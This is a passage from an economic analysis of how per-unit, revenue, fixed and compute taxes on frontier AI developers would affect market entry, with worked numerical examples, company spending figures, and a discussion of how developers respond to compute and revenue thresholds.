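Two earlier papers established the main results for such firms under free entry. Besley (1989), in *Commodity taxation and imperfect competition*, studied per-unit taxes. According to Hamilton's restatement of the findings, a per-unit tax always reduces total output, and the price rises by more than the tax if the demand curve flattens as output grows. If demand is a straight line and the number of firms can be a fraction, the price rises by exactly the tax. A small tax increases welfare only if the price rises by less than the tax. Such a tax can increase welfare even if it prevents no harm, because a firm that leaves no longer pays its fixed cost, while its rivals serve most of its customers.

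Delipalla and Keen (1991), in *The Comparison Between Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Imperfect Competition*, extended the comparison to revenue taxes. With free entry, a revenue tax increases welfare in every case where a per-unit tax does, and in some others. A government that needs to raise a given sum serves consumers best by relying on revenue taxes as much as possible.

That ranking is less certain when customers value variety, because a firm's exit then hurts them even if prices stay the same. Schröder (2004), in *The Comparison between Ad Valorem and Unit Taxes under Monopolistic Competition*, compares a revenue tax with a per-unit tax that raises the same amount when products differ. The revenue tax drives out more firms, but welfare is still higher than under the per-unit tax because prices rise less.

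Kroft and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for American grocery stores. They compared stores in neighbouring counties on either side of state borders, where sales taxes differ. Higher sales taxes reduced both the quantity sold and the variety of products on sale, with the effect on variety about a third as large. They estimate that stores already offered too little variety, so per-unit taxes would have been more efficient than percentage taxes. Although a shop can drop a product far more easily than an AI developer can close, the study does show a percentage tax reducing variety in a real market.

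For a tax on risk, it may make more sense to compare taxes that reduce use by the same amount, as Dröge and Schröder (2005) do in *Corrective Ad Valorem and Unit Taxes*. They find that a per-unit tax leaves more firms in the market than a revenue tax does and raises less revenue. In the market with a fixed budget, for example, a revenue tax of 15% and a per-unit tax of about 7.06 both raise the price to 70.6 and reduce use from 100 units to 85. The revenue tax collects 900 and leaves each of the five developers with 340 before fixed costs, so one has to leave. The per-unit tax collects only 600, so all five stay.

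### When developers are unequal

So far, we have assumed that all developers are the same size and equally efficient. Real newcomers are usually smaller and less efficient than the companies they challenge, and in that case either tax can be the one that keeps them out.

Suppose the example market has one established developer with a marginal cost of 40 and one entrant with a marginal cost of 70. Each has a fixed cost of 350. The established developer sells 50 units and the entrant sells 20, at a price of 90. The entrant earns 400 before fixed costs, leaving a profit of 50.

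First, suppose both developers use one token per unit of service. A tax of 2 per token would raise about 137. The entrant would earn 374 before fixed costs and stay. A levy that raised the same sum would be about 69 per developer, and the entrant would leave.

Now suppose the entrant's model is small and cheap but needs four tokens per unit of service, perhaps because it reasons for longer. A tax of 0.7 per token adds 0.7 to the established developer's marginal cost and 2.8 to the entrant's. The entrant's operating profit falls to 337, so it leaves. If both developers had stayed, the tax would have raised about 87. A levy of about 43 on each would have raised the same amount and left the entrant with a profit of about 7.

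The established developer would gain from this token tax even if the entrant stayed. Its operating profit would rise from 2,500 to about 2,547, because the tax raises its costs by less than the entrant's. Once the entrant left, the established developer would be a monopolist. A company with an efficient model might therefore support a token tax for the same reason that a large company might support a levy.

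How heavily a tax weighs on a developer depends mainly on the number of taxed units per dollar of sales. A token tax weighs most on developers that compete by selling cheap tokens, while a fixed levy weighs most on those with few sales. A revenue tax is hardest on developers with thin margins. In this example, 1% of the price is 0.9, which is 4.5% of the entrant's margin of 20 and 1.8% of the established developer's margin of 50.

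### Which assumptions fit frontier AI

Frontier AI in 2026 partly resembles each of these markets. Developers must commit to chips and data centres well before they know what demand will be, and they often limit use when capacity runs short. This is similar to the example market, in which each developer chooses a quantity. In economic theory, firms that first build capacity and then compete on price can reach the same prices and quantities as firms that choose quantities directly.

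Price competition is also strong, at least for routine work. Developers publish prices per million tokens, and a business that reaches models through a common software interface can often switch by changing a few lines of code. If models were identical and every developer had spare capacity, competition would push the price down to the marginal cost of 40. Competing developers could not then recover their training costs, so the market would support only one. Several companies sell frontier models, which suggests that competition is weaker than this, but investors may be covering losses.

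Product differences soften the competition. One model may be better at programming and another at handling long documents. A company that has built its tests, prompts and security reviews around one model would also face costs in switching, even if the code is easy to change. Salop's circle captures such preferences reasonably well, but its fixed positions suit AI less well, because developers release new models often and each release is a chance to move closer to a rival's customers.

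Large customers negotiate their own terms, which brings part of the market closer to Metcalf and Norman's case of individual prices. Most individual users use a free service or pay a standard monthly fee. A token tax doesn't directly make another question more expensive for them, so a developer might tighten usage limits instead.

The hardest assumption to defend is that total use, or total spending, stays the same whatever the price. AI use has grown as prices have fallen, which suggests that customers respond to price, but how much they respond is uncertain because models improved at the same time. A company that relies on AI to write its software may barely react to a 10% price increase, while someone using it to summarize emails may stop.

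If a tax exempts open models that people run on their own machines, as Mark Cuban suggested, competition from those models would limit how far taxed developers can raise their prices. Those developers would then be much like the ones whose buyers would pay no more than 70, and a per-unit tax could reduce their number almost as easily as a fixed levy.

The developers' own suppliers can change the result as well. The example keeps the marginal cost at 40, but advanced AI chips come from very few companies, which can adjust their prices. Peitz and Reisinger (2009), in *Indirect Taxation in Vertical Oligopoly*, study markets in which both the sellers and their suppliers are concentrated. In the long run, a tax can drive out suppliers as well as sellers, which makes supplies more expensive and pushes the final price up further. A forecast that treats chip prices as fixed could therefore underestimate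 the increase. (Developers also choose how much to spend on training, so rivalry between them could raise F itself.)

The example market probably exaggerates how many developers a modest per-unit tax would remove, because it leaves out differences between models. The markets with no exit are even less realistic, since they don't allow total use or spending to respond normally to price. For established developers with similar models and no close untaxed rivals, a per-unit tax would most likely remove some developers, but fewer than a levy that raised the same modest sum. That ranking is much less certain for newcomers, whose models may use far more tokens for each dollar they earn.

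A levy has a more predictable effect than a per-unit tax. In all of these markets, a large enough levy reduces the number of identical developers that can cover their costs, and no levy increases it. A per-unit tax can reduce the number, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending mainly on how much customers cut back when all developers raise their prices together.

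## Is a tax on compute a per-unit tax or a fixed one?

A tax on compute (computing power) is usually both. A tax on each FLOP or hour of chip time adds to the fixed cost F, as a levy does, when the developer uses the compute for training, and to the marginal cost c when the developer uses it to answer users' requests.

### Two taxes in one

Suppose each developer in the example market has a fixed cost of 350, with 280 spent on compute for training and experiments and 70 on staff and other expenses. The whole marginal cost of 40 is inference compute. Without a tax, five developers each sell 20 units and earn 400 before fixed costs.

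A 10% tax on training compute alone raises each developer's fixed cost by 28, to 378. The price doesn't change and each developer still earns 400, so all five stay. A 10% tax on inference alone raises the marginal cost to 44. The five developers then sell 19.3 units each at a price of 63.3, and each earns (120 − 4)²/36, or 373.8. This is still more than the fixed cost of 350, so all five stay.

With the tax on both training and inference, five developers would earn 373.8 each, less than the fixed cost of 378, so one has to leave. The other four then earn 538 each and can stay. A legislator who checked the taxes on training and inference separately would wrongly conclude that no developer would leave. All five can stay at a rate of up to 17.9% on training alone or 19.4% on inference alone, but only up to 9.2% on both.

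If all five developers stayed, the training half of the 10% tax would bring in about a quarter of the revenue but cause slightly more than half of the lost profit. It would collect 28 from each developer and lower that developer's profit by 28. The inference half would collect 77 from each but lower its profit by only 26, because the price would rise.

A compute tax is therefore more like a levy when research makes up more of the compute bill. In the example, each developer spends 280 on training compute and 800 on inference. At the highest rate that keeps all five developers in the market, the tax raises about 486, compared with 250 from a levy and 725 from a per-unit tax. If inference compute accounts for only 14 of the marginal cost of 40, a developer spends 280 on each kind of compute. The highest rate then rises to 13.4%, but revenue falls to about 373.

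### How developers divide their spending

Real developers resemble the second case more than the first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's finances, has broken down the spending of three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers much smaller than the third, and they published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The figures are in millions of dollars.

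| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research and training compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | (included above) | 86 | 48 |
| Research share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |

The Anthropic column comes from press reports, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for inference in 2024, then split it about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

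Research takes a larger share of spending in OpenAI's more recent accounts, although they cover all spending and not just compute. In the first quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $8.6 billion on research and development and $3.5 billion on supplying its services, mostly on inference, as 龙 reported in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (2026), a Chinese article based on figures from The Information. Its operating loss of $9.3 billion implies total costs of about $15 billion, so research and development made up 57% of the total and supplying its services 23%.

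Comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI need some care. Both sell models through the clouds of partners such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026. OpenAI's accounts therefore left out some of its models' inference.

Anthropic's 2026 accounts are newer still, but they report all compute as a single figure. In the third quarter the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Changes over time give a rough idea of how much of that spending is fixed. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew 14-fold while compute spending grew less than fourfold, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945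 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Compute spending would grow more slowly than revenue if much of it were fixed, but more efficient models would have the same effect.

The pattern reversed between the second and third quarters of 2026, when revenue grew by 47% and compute spending by nearly 80%. Anthropic blamed the resulting fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

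Developers in the example market spend two thirds of their revenue on inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent the same share between August and December 2025, or $4 billion out of $6 billion. But the example developers spend only 23% of revenue on research compute, while Anthropic spent about 91% in 2025. The difference is partly because a fast-growing company trains models for the sales it expects later, so a single year's accounts overstate its fixed costs.

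### What it costs to train a model

"Training compute" can mean the final run that produces a finished model or everything that leads up to it. A developer also pays for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data (training material written by other models), and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's published size and the price of chip time.

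OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. The final training runs for all the models it released made up 9.6% of that, or roughly $500 million. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million (about $32 million) and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million (about $27 million). The margins of error are wide. For example, one MiniMax video model might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train.

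Companies rarely disclose such figures, and Denain and Wu's estimates stop at models from 2025. Costs have risen since. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If half of that still goes to research and a tenth of research spending goes to final runs, OpenAI will spend about $2.5 billion on final runs this year. Either share could have changed, so this is only a rough estimate.

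A tax on "training" could be trivial or decisive depending on whether it covers experiments. If final runs make up a tenth of the 280 in the example market, a 10% tax on them alone costs each developer 2.8 instead of 28.

A tax on all research compute, including experiments, would also raise leaders' fixed costs by more than followers' if followers need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by learning from published papers and rumours which ideas work, or by training on a leading model's answers. MiniMax is consistent with this. It devotes the largest share of its research compute to final runs, and Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to show whether followers generally need fewer experiments.

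### Developers with few customers

A newcomer that trains its own model pays a compute tax mostly on its fixed costs, because it has few sales. In the example market, a developer pays 28 for training under the 10% tax, even if it has no customers. A developer that sells 20 units pays 108 in total, or 5.4 per unit. One that sells 5 units pays 48, or 9.6 per unit, and training accounts for more than half of that.

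By Epoch AI's figures, a 10% tax on all compute would have cost Anthropic about 15% of its 2025 revenue, MiniMax 34% and Z.ai 71%. A 10% tax on inference compute alone would have cost them 6%, 7% and 3%, respectively. The two Chinese companies stand in here for small developers anywhere, since an American tax might not reach them. By the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's sales had grown, a 10% tax on all its compute would have cost about 6% of its revenue.

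A newcomer may also have to pay for training more than once. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A newcomer that had to replace its models at this pace would owe tax on training again within months.

A compute tax is closer to a per-unit tax for a company that adapts an open-weight model, which anyone can download, than for one that trains its own. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sacra. Suppose such a company spends 30 on compute to adapt a model instead of 280 to train one, with the same 70 of other fixed costs. The 10% tax then adds 3 to its fixed costs. If it sells 5 units, it also pays 20 in tax on inference, so 87% of its tax bill varies with sales.

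For this company, a compute tax is nearly a per-unit tax. With five developers in the market, the tax would raise the company's break-even scale from 5 units to 5.3, while a developer that trains from scratch would see its break-even scale rise from 17.5 units to 19.6. The company doesn't have to run the model itself, since American firms such as Fireworks sell access to Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.

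But somebody still has to train the open-weight model. If a developer trains it in a country without the tax, companies in the taxing country can build on it without anyone having paid tax on its training. So a compute tax could reduce the number of companies that train models there while leaving plenty that sell AI services.

### Taxing hardware and taxing its use

Writers on AI taxes use "compute tax" to mean quite different things. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, applies the term both to a tax on companies that operate data centres and to a tax on people who buy AI services. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) also opposes such taxes, but it distinguishes a stock tax on hardware, such as chips and data centres, from a flow tax on what the hardware produces, such as tokens and images. The post takes this distinction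 from Korinek and Lockwood.

That distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between fixed and per-unit taxes. A tax on chip time used for training is a tax on a flow, because the developer owes nothing for an idle chip. It is still a fixed cost, because the number of hours doesn't depend on sales. Irwin and colleagues classify both a FLOP tax and a token tax as "usage-based", and in a sense both are. But a token tax depends on how much customers use the model, while a FLOP tax depends on how much the developer uses its chips, including chips that have never served a customer.

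A stock tax is owed on hardware whether or not anyone uses it. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An annual stock tax of 1% of the construction cost would be $380 million. A tax on electricity of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would be about $88 million if the centre drew its full gigawatt all year, and half that if it drew half as much.

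The four most likely tax bases can be set out by how much of each falls on fixed costs.

| What the government taxes | How much falls on fixed costs | In the example market |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | None | 0% |
| Inference compute | None, if the definition leaves out research | 0% |
| All compute | About half at OpenAI, 60% at Anthropic, 79% at MiniMax, 95% at Z.ai | 26% |
| Chips or data centres owned | All of it in the short run; about the same share as for all compute once owners adjust the amount they own | 100%, then 26% |

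Neither a tax on tokens nor a tax on inference compute changes F, but the two burden different models. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for its Sonnet 5.5 model and $50 for the more capable Fable 5.1, according to Sacra. A tax of 50 cents per million output tokens would be 5% of Sonnet's price and 1% of Fable's. A tax on inference compute would fall more heavily on whichever model uses more compute per token. It would also cover free users, who use the developer's compute but don't pay for tokens.

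The condition in the second row of the table could be hard to meet, because developers use inference to build models. They run finished models to write synthetic data. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, consists largely of inference. Cloud companies already record whether a customer's job is training or inference, as Irwin and colleagues note, but a tax on everything that looks like inference to them would also fall on part of the research budget.

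Under the ownership tax in the last row, developers would pay indirectly for the hardware they rent. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those companies would owe the tax, but they couldn't pass on much of it at once, because it doesn't change how many chips they already have available to rent. Over a few years they would buy fewer chips, rents would rise, and the developers would pay more for both training and inference. Google and Meta, which own huge numbers of chips and also develop models, would owe the tax directly.

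Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a tax on compute meant to target risk from frontier models would fall mostly on other users.

### When fixed costs are a choice

A developer chooses how much research to do, and does more when it expects to sell more, although we have so far assumed that it needs a set amount. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). OpenAI's spending on research compute also grew, though much more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

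A tax on research compute is only partly like a fixed levy, because a developer can reduce the tax by doing less research. Whether cutting research helps the developer survive depends on what the research was for.

Suppose research only wins customers from rivals and doesn't enlarge the market. Each of five developers spends 280 on research and earns an operating profit of 400. Suppose also that spending 1% more, which costs a developer 2.8, raises its operating profit by 0.7%, which is also 2.8. No developer then has a reason to spend more or less. If the government puts a 10% tax on research compute, all five cut back until spending another 1% is worth its cost again, which happens when each one's research bill, including the tax, is back at 280. Each then buys about 254.5 of compute and pays 25.5 in tax. Because all five have cut back together, none has lost customers, and each still earns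 an operating profit of 400.

In this case the tax doesn't reduce profits or drive out any developers, however high the rate. All five would stay even under the 10% tax on all compute, which drove one out earlier. Each would earn 373.8, spend about 262 on research including the tax, and pay 70 in other fixed costs.

At the opposite extreme, a model might be worthless unless its developer spends the full 280 on it. Developers then can't cut back, so the tax works exactly like a fixed levy of 28. Frontier AI probably lies somewhere in between. Developers compete with one another for customers, but better models have also brought new customers into the market, and a developer that spends too little on research may have nothing people want to buy. Nobody has measured the balance, so the calculations that treat all 280 as fixed are best read as an upper bound on how much this part of the tax could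 affect entry.

Inference, by contrast, is less variable in the short run than it looks, because developers reserve capacity years ahead. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion in November 2026, with $70 billion due within a year, according to Sacra. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. OpenAI had committed to about $665 billion of compute by the end of 2025, according to 龙.

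A developer carries more risk if the tax applies to the compute it reserves rather than the compute it uses. Suppose a developer in the example market has reserved enough compute for 20 units, and the tax is 4 per unit's worth of compute. If demand is poor and it sells only 15 units, a tax on used compute costs it 60, while a tax on reserved compute still costs it 80, or about 5.3 per unit sold. The tax on reserved compute is a fixed cost until the developer signs its next contract, and it is the greatest burden for a newcomer that has overestimated its sales. The developer can reserve less in the next contract, so the tax then becomes a marginal cost again.

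## How do developers respond to thresholds and per-run charges?

A developer can avoid a threshold levy by staying just below the threshold, and it can reduce per-run charges by training less often. A developer that does neither pays as it would under any fixed levy. Companies in other industries cluster just below such thresholds, or at least report that they are below them. There is no documented case of an AI developer keeping a model below one.

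### The gap above a threshold

Suppose a government charges 50 to any developer that trains a model with more than 100 units of compute, and each unit above 100 adds 2 to the developer's profit after the cost of that unit. A developer that wants to use 110 units would gain 20 by exceeding the threshold but pay 50, so it stops at 100. One that wants to use 140 would gain 80, so it exceeds the threshold and pays the charge. One that wants to use 125 would do equally well either way. In general, if the charge is L and each unit above the threshold adds a net profit of g, no developer trains a model using an amount of compute between the threshold and L/g units above it.

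The gap above the threshold is wider if the last units of compute are worth less than the earlier ones, as they usually are. A developer then loses almost nothing by training a model slightly smaller than it prefers, and the loss grows with the square of the reduction. Even a small levy can therefore create a fairly wide gap.

A charge on only the excess over a threshold does not create a range of run sizes that developers skip. If the rate is 1 for each unit beyond 100, a developer that gains 2 per unit still trains its run of 110 and owes 10. Developers that gain less than 1 per unit stop at exactly 100, so some may cluster there.

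The number of developers now depends on which market one counts. Suppose eight developers want runs of 80, 90, 105, 110, 115, 120, 150 and 200. Without the levy of 50, six of them train above the line. With it, four cut their runs to 100 and only two remain above, though all eight are still in business. Someone interested in customers' choices might count eight developers, and someone interested in the largest models might count two. (A run of 100 is hardly safer than one of 105.)

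A threshold levy could bring in new small firms. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, show that a fixed charge on firms above a set size lowers wages by reducing demand for workers. Lower wages let more small firms start, and the firms that pay the charge grow larger than before. For AI, the equivalent would be lower chip prices or researcher pay, which is plausible only if developers above the threshold account for much of the demand.

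In a market with few firms, a threshold can also help developers restrict output. In the example market, a levy of 60 on every developer would force one of the five out. Suppose instead that only developers selling more than 18 units owe it. All five then sell exactly 18, and the price rises from 60 to 70. Each earns 540 before its fixed cost of 350, compared with 400 without the levy. A developer that sold more would gain at most 36, which is less than the levy. The government collects nothing, and the threshold in effect lets the developers act as a cartel at their customers' expense.

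### Evidence from other lines

French companies that reach 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other things. Garicano and colleagues studied the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls along a smooth curve as size increases. Compared with that curve, they found a spike in firms with 49 employees, a shortage of firms with 50 to about 58, and fewer large firms. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

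The French rules are estimated to cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Nearly all of that cost grew with the workforce, and the estimate of the fixed part was slightly negative. The rules are therefore closer to a per-unit tax that starts at a threshold than to a fixed charge.

Some of the spike may come from firms under-reporting their size. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted each firm's workforce from payroll records, which are harder to falsify, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating could explain much, and they estimated similar costs from payroll data because their method relies mainly on the shortage of larger firms. Close to the threshold, though, false reporting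 looks like the better explanation.

American companies take real steps to stay below regulatory thresholds, although these steps have little to do with their operations. Several disclosure rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) examined thresholds at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, using company filings from 1994 to 2018. They compared years when each threshold applied with years when it didn't. Companies bunched below the thresholds only when the rules were in force, and they didn't bunch at amounts that triggered no rule.

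The largest companies willing to shrink their float to stay below each line would otherwise have had floats of $27 million, $95 million and $838 million, about 8%, 27% and 20% above the lines. They mostly replaced shares with debt, and the study found no change in their investment. In the final version, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) estimate that each set of rules costs companies near the lines 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. The rules discouraged private companies from going public more than they pushed public companies to go private. The 2022 draft suggests that this is because some of the costs are upfront and can't be recovered, as with an entry levy.

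A developer can stay below a compute threshold only by training a smaller model or finding a substitute for training, so bunching below the threshold should be harder for it than for a company that can stay below a financial threshold by using more debt. Growth also limits how long any company stays below a threshold. "You're going to cross that threshold eventually," Ewens told Columbia Business School. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). A developer whose training compute grew at that rate would go from the threshold to 25% above it in about two months.

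### Do AI developers stay below the lines?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise (European Commission, 2025). The provider of such a model has to evaluate it and report serious incidents, among other duties. New York and California set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. The AI developer Cohere warned in *The Limits of Thresholds* that such thresholds could encourage companies to game them instead of dealing with risks. Nobody has documented a model that a developer kept small to stay under a threshold.

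The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Garicano and colleagues had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms, whereas *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counts only about 20 models above the European threshold at the end of 2024, and none known to be above 10^26. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and their errors could easily be larger than the gap they are looking for. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that 103 to 306 models will be above the European threshold by the end of 2028. If that is right, a proper test may become possible.

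The European threshold is also flexible. The Commission can designate a model that falls below it, and a provider above it can present evidence that its model poses no systemic risk, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*. Stopping just short of the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee an exemption. A tax with a fixed threshold and a large charge for crossing it would give developers a much stronger reason to bunch just below it.

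### Charging for each training run

A charge on each run gives developers a reason to wait longer between runs. The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company.

Suppose a new run costs K plus a levy of L, and each year of age reduces a model's annual earnings by v. If the developer trains a new model every T years, its runs cost (K + L)/T a year. Its model is T/2 years old on average, so ageing costs it vT/2 a year. The total is

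(K + L)/T + vT/2.

Waiting longer lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2(K + L)/v).

Suppose K is 350, as in the example market, and v is 700. Without a levy, the developer then trains once a year. A levy of 73.5, or 21% of K, lengthens the interval between training runs to 1.1 years, because the square root of 1.21 is 1.1. It also raises the yearly cost of training and ageing by 10%, from 700 to 770.

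Waiting saves the developer little. The levy would have cost it 73.5 a year if it had kept training annually, and waiting reduces that to 70. Suppose the 400 that each of the five developers earns already allows for ageing. All five could then afford a levy of 50 per run if they had to train every year, and just under 52 if they chose the best interval. A per-run charge therefore has almost the same effect as an annual levy on the number of developers the market can support.

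The effect on the pace of training is also modest. Azhar described Anthropic's reliance on recent models, which suggests a short cycle. A levy of 21% of the cost of developing a model would lengthen a six-month cycle by about 18 days. If the levy were 21% of the cost of the final run alone, and that run made up a tenth of the development cost, the delay would be about two days.

These figures treat v as fixed, but a model loses customers partly because rivals release better ones. If every developer waits longer between releases, each model loses customers more slowly, so developers can wait even longer. If v were 10% lower under the same levy, the interval would be 1.16 years instead of 1.1.

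A flat charge per run also gives developers a reason to combine small runs into large ones. If the charge is 50 per run, a developer pays 200 for four runs of 100 units each, but only 50 for a single run of 400 units. It might therefore train one large model and make smaller ones from it, even though the tax is aimed at the risks of large models. A newcomer that can afford only one small run can't reduce its charge this way.

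Two developers could also share a run. In the example market, each would then pay 175 for training instead of 350, and a levy of 50 per run would raise each developer's saving from 175 to 200. Frontier developers seldom share runs now, evidently because secrecy, competition law and the prospect of selling the same model as a rival outweigh the saving. A small levy wouldn't change that, but a large one might. With a levy of 226 per run, the market would have six sellers and three models if developers paired up, compared with four sellers and four models if each trained alone.

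### What counts as one run?

A developer can put off a new training run by improving the model it already has. Training usually begins with pre-training, a long run on a very large dataset, followed by post-training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, while post-training improvements could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They would count only pre-training compute towards a threshold, because developers and their customers fine-tune models repeatedly and remeasuring each time would be impractical.

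That may be sensible for a rule that decides which models to examine more closely, but in a tax it would leave a large part of development uncharged. That part has grown since 2024, because developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

Rules and proposals differ on when further training counts toward the original model and when it creates a new one. The final New York text, from the New York State Senate, adds the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the original run's total. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Draft European guidelines, which *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* summarizes, treat a large new pre-training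 run as a new model. They treat a fine-tuned model as a version of the old one unless the change takes more than a third of the original compute and alters what the model can do.

If a per-run levy used the European one-third test, a developer could make three updates of 30% each without owing for a new run, unless the law added them together. A levy due at the start of a run would also charge developers for failed runs, while one due on release would not cover models that a company uses only internally. A charge per FLOP avoids most of these problems, because splitting or merging runs leaves the total unchanged.

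Developers can also use splitting to stay below thresholds. Garicano and colleagues found that the break at 50 employees was less pronounced when they counted employees across whole business groups, which suggests that some groups had divided themselves into smaller firms. New York prevents this for its revenue threshold by including affiliates' revenue. But it measures compute separately for each model, so a developer could train several specialized models, each below 10^26 operations, and send each request to the most suitable one.

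Another substitute is to let a smaller model work longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can train with about 100 times less compute if it uses 100 to 1,000 times more for inference. This swaps part of the fixed cost F for a higher marginal cost c, which might suit a developer with a few customers with hard problems but would be far too expensive for one that serves millions of people.

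### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. A developer can train one large "teacher", pay the levy once and sell several "students" made from it. A rival that can get enough of the teacher's outputs can also train a student on them, without doing a large run or paying the levy itself.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model, even if their own training took far less compute (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The governor objected that the bill as a whole imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature rewrote it without the distillation clause. So if a developer trains a new model from scratch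 on a frontier model's answers, only the new model's own training compute seems to count toward the threshold.

The European rule goes somewhat further because it counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. That seems to cover the compute the teacher uses to write the answers, but not the far larger run that trained the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the law is unclear about students whose teachers are below the threshold. They recommend assuming that reusing a model can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of 10. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as 2 × 10^25 and cross the European threshold.

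Closing this loophole would make market entry harder, because companies that distil are often followers with little money, and a strict clause would charge them the same levy as the leader they copied. Without such a clause, companies can avoid the levy by distilling, much as they can avoid most of a tax on training compute by adapting an open-weight model.

### Compute lines and revenue lines

A compute threshold applies to a developer when it trains a large enough model, while a revenue threshold applies when it sells enough. Heim and Koessler prefer compute for safety rules because a developer can estimate it before training and a cloud provider can check it. They add that compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold exempts small developers. But a well-funded newcomer can finance a run above the threshold long before it has customers.

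Suppose a newcomer spends 350 on training and has an even chance of earning 900 or nothing. Its average profit is 100 before any levy. If training triggers the levy, the newcomer enters only if the levy is no more than 100. If sales trigger it, the newcomer pays only when it succeeds, so it can accept a levy of up to 200. It would also pay from sales revenue instead of its investors' money.

New York's amended law defines a large developer by revenue of more than $500 million, as California's does, instead of by spending on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer with less revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations still has to publish basic information and report incidents, but it doesn't owe the state's assessment. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a newcomer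 that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028. A new laboratory inside a big company doesn't get this delay, since its affiliates' revenue counts from the first day.

Revenue thresholds also create ranges that companies want to avoid. If a flat levy of $5 million applied above $500 million, and each extra dollar of sales brought 20 cents of profit, no company would want revenue between $500 million and $525 million. A company whose sales double every year would probably go from below that range to above it in a single year. Ewens and colleagues consider revenue much harder to manipulate than public float, although an AI developer could sell through a partner and record only its share of the revenue. The more serious weakness for a tax on risk is that a revenue threshold misses a developer with a dangerous model and few sales.

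Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. Computing gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold each year. Better algorithms have also had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At that rate, a developer a year from now could use about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP, and would owe nothing under a levy that starts at 10^26.

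## What happened to entry in other industries?

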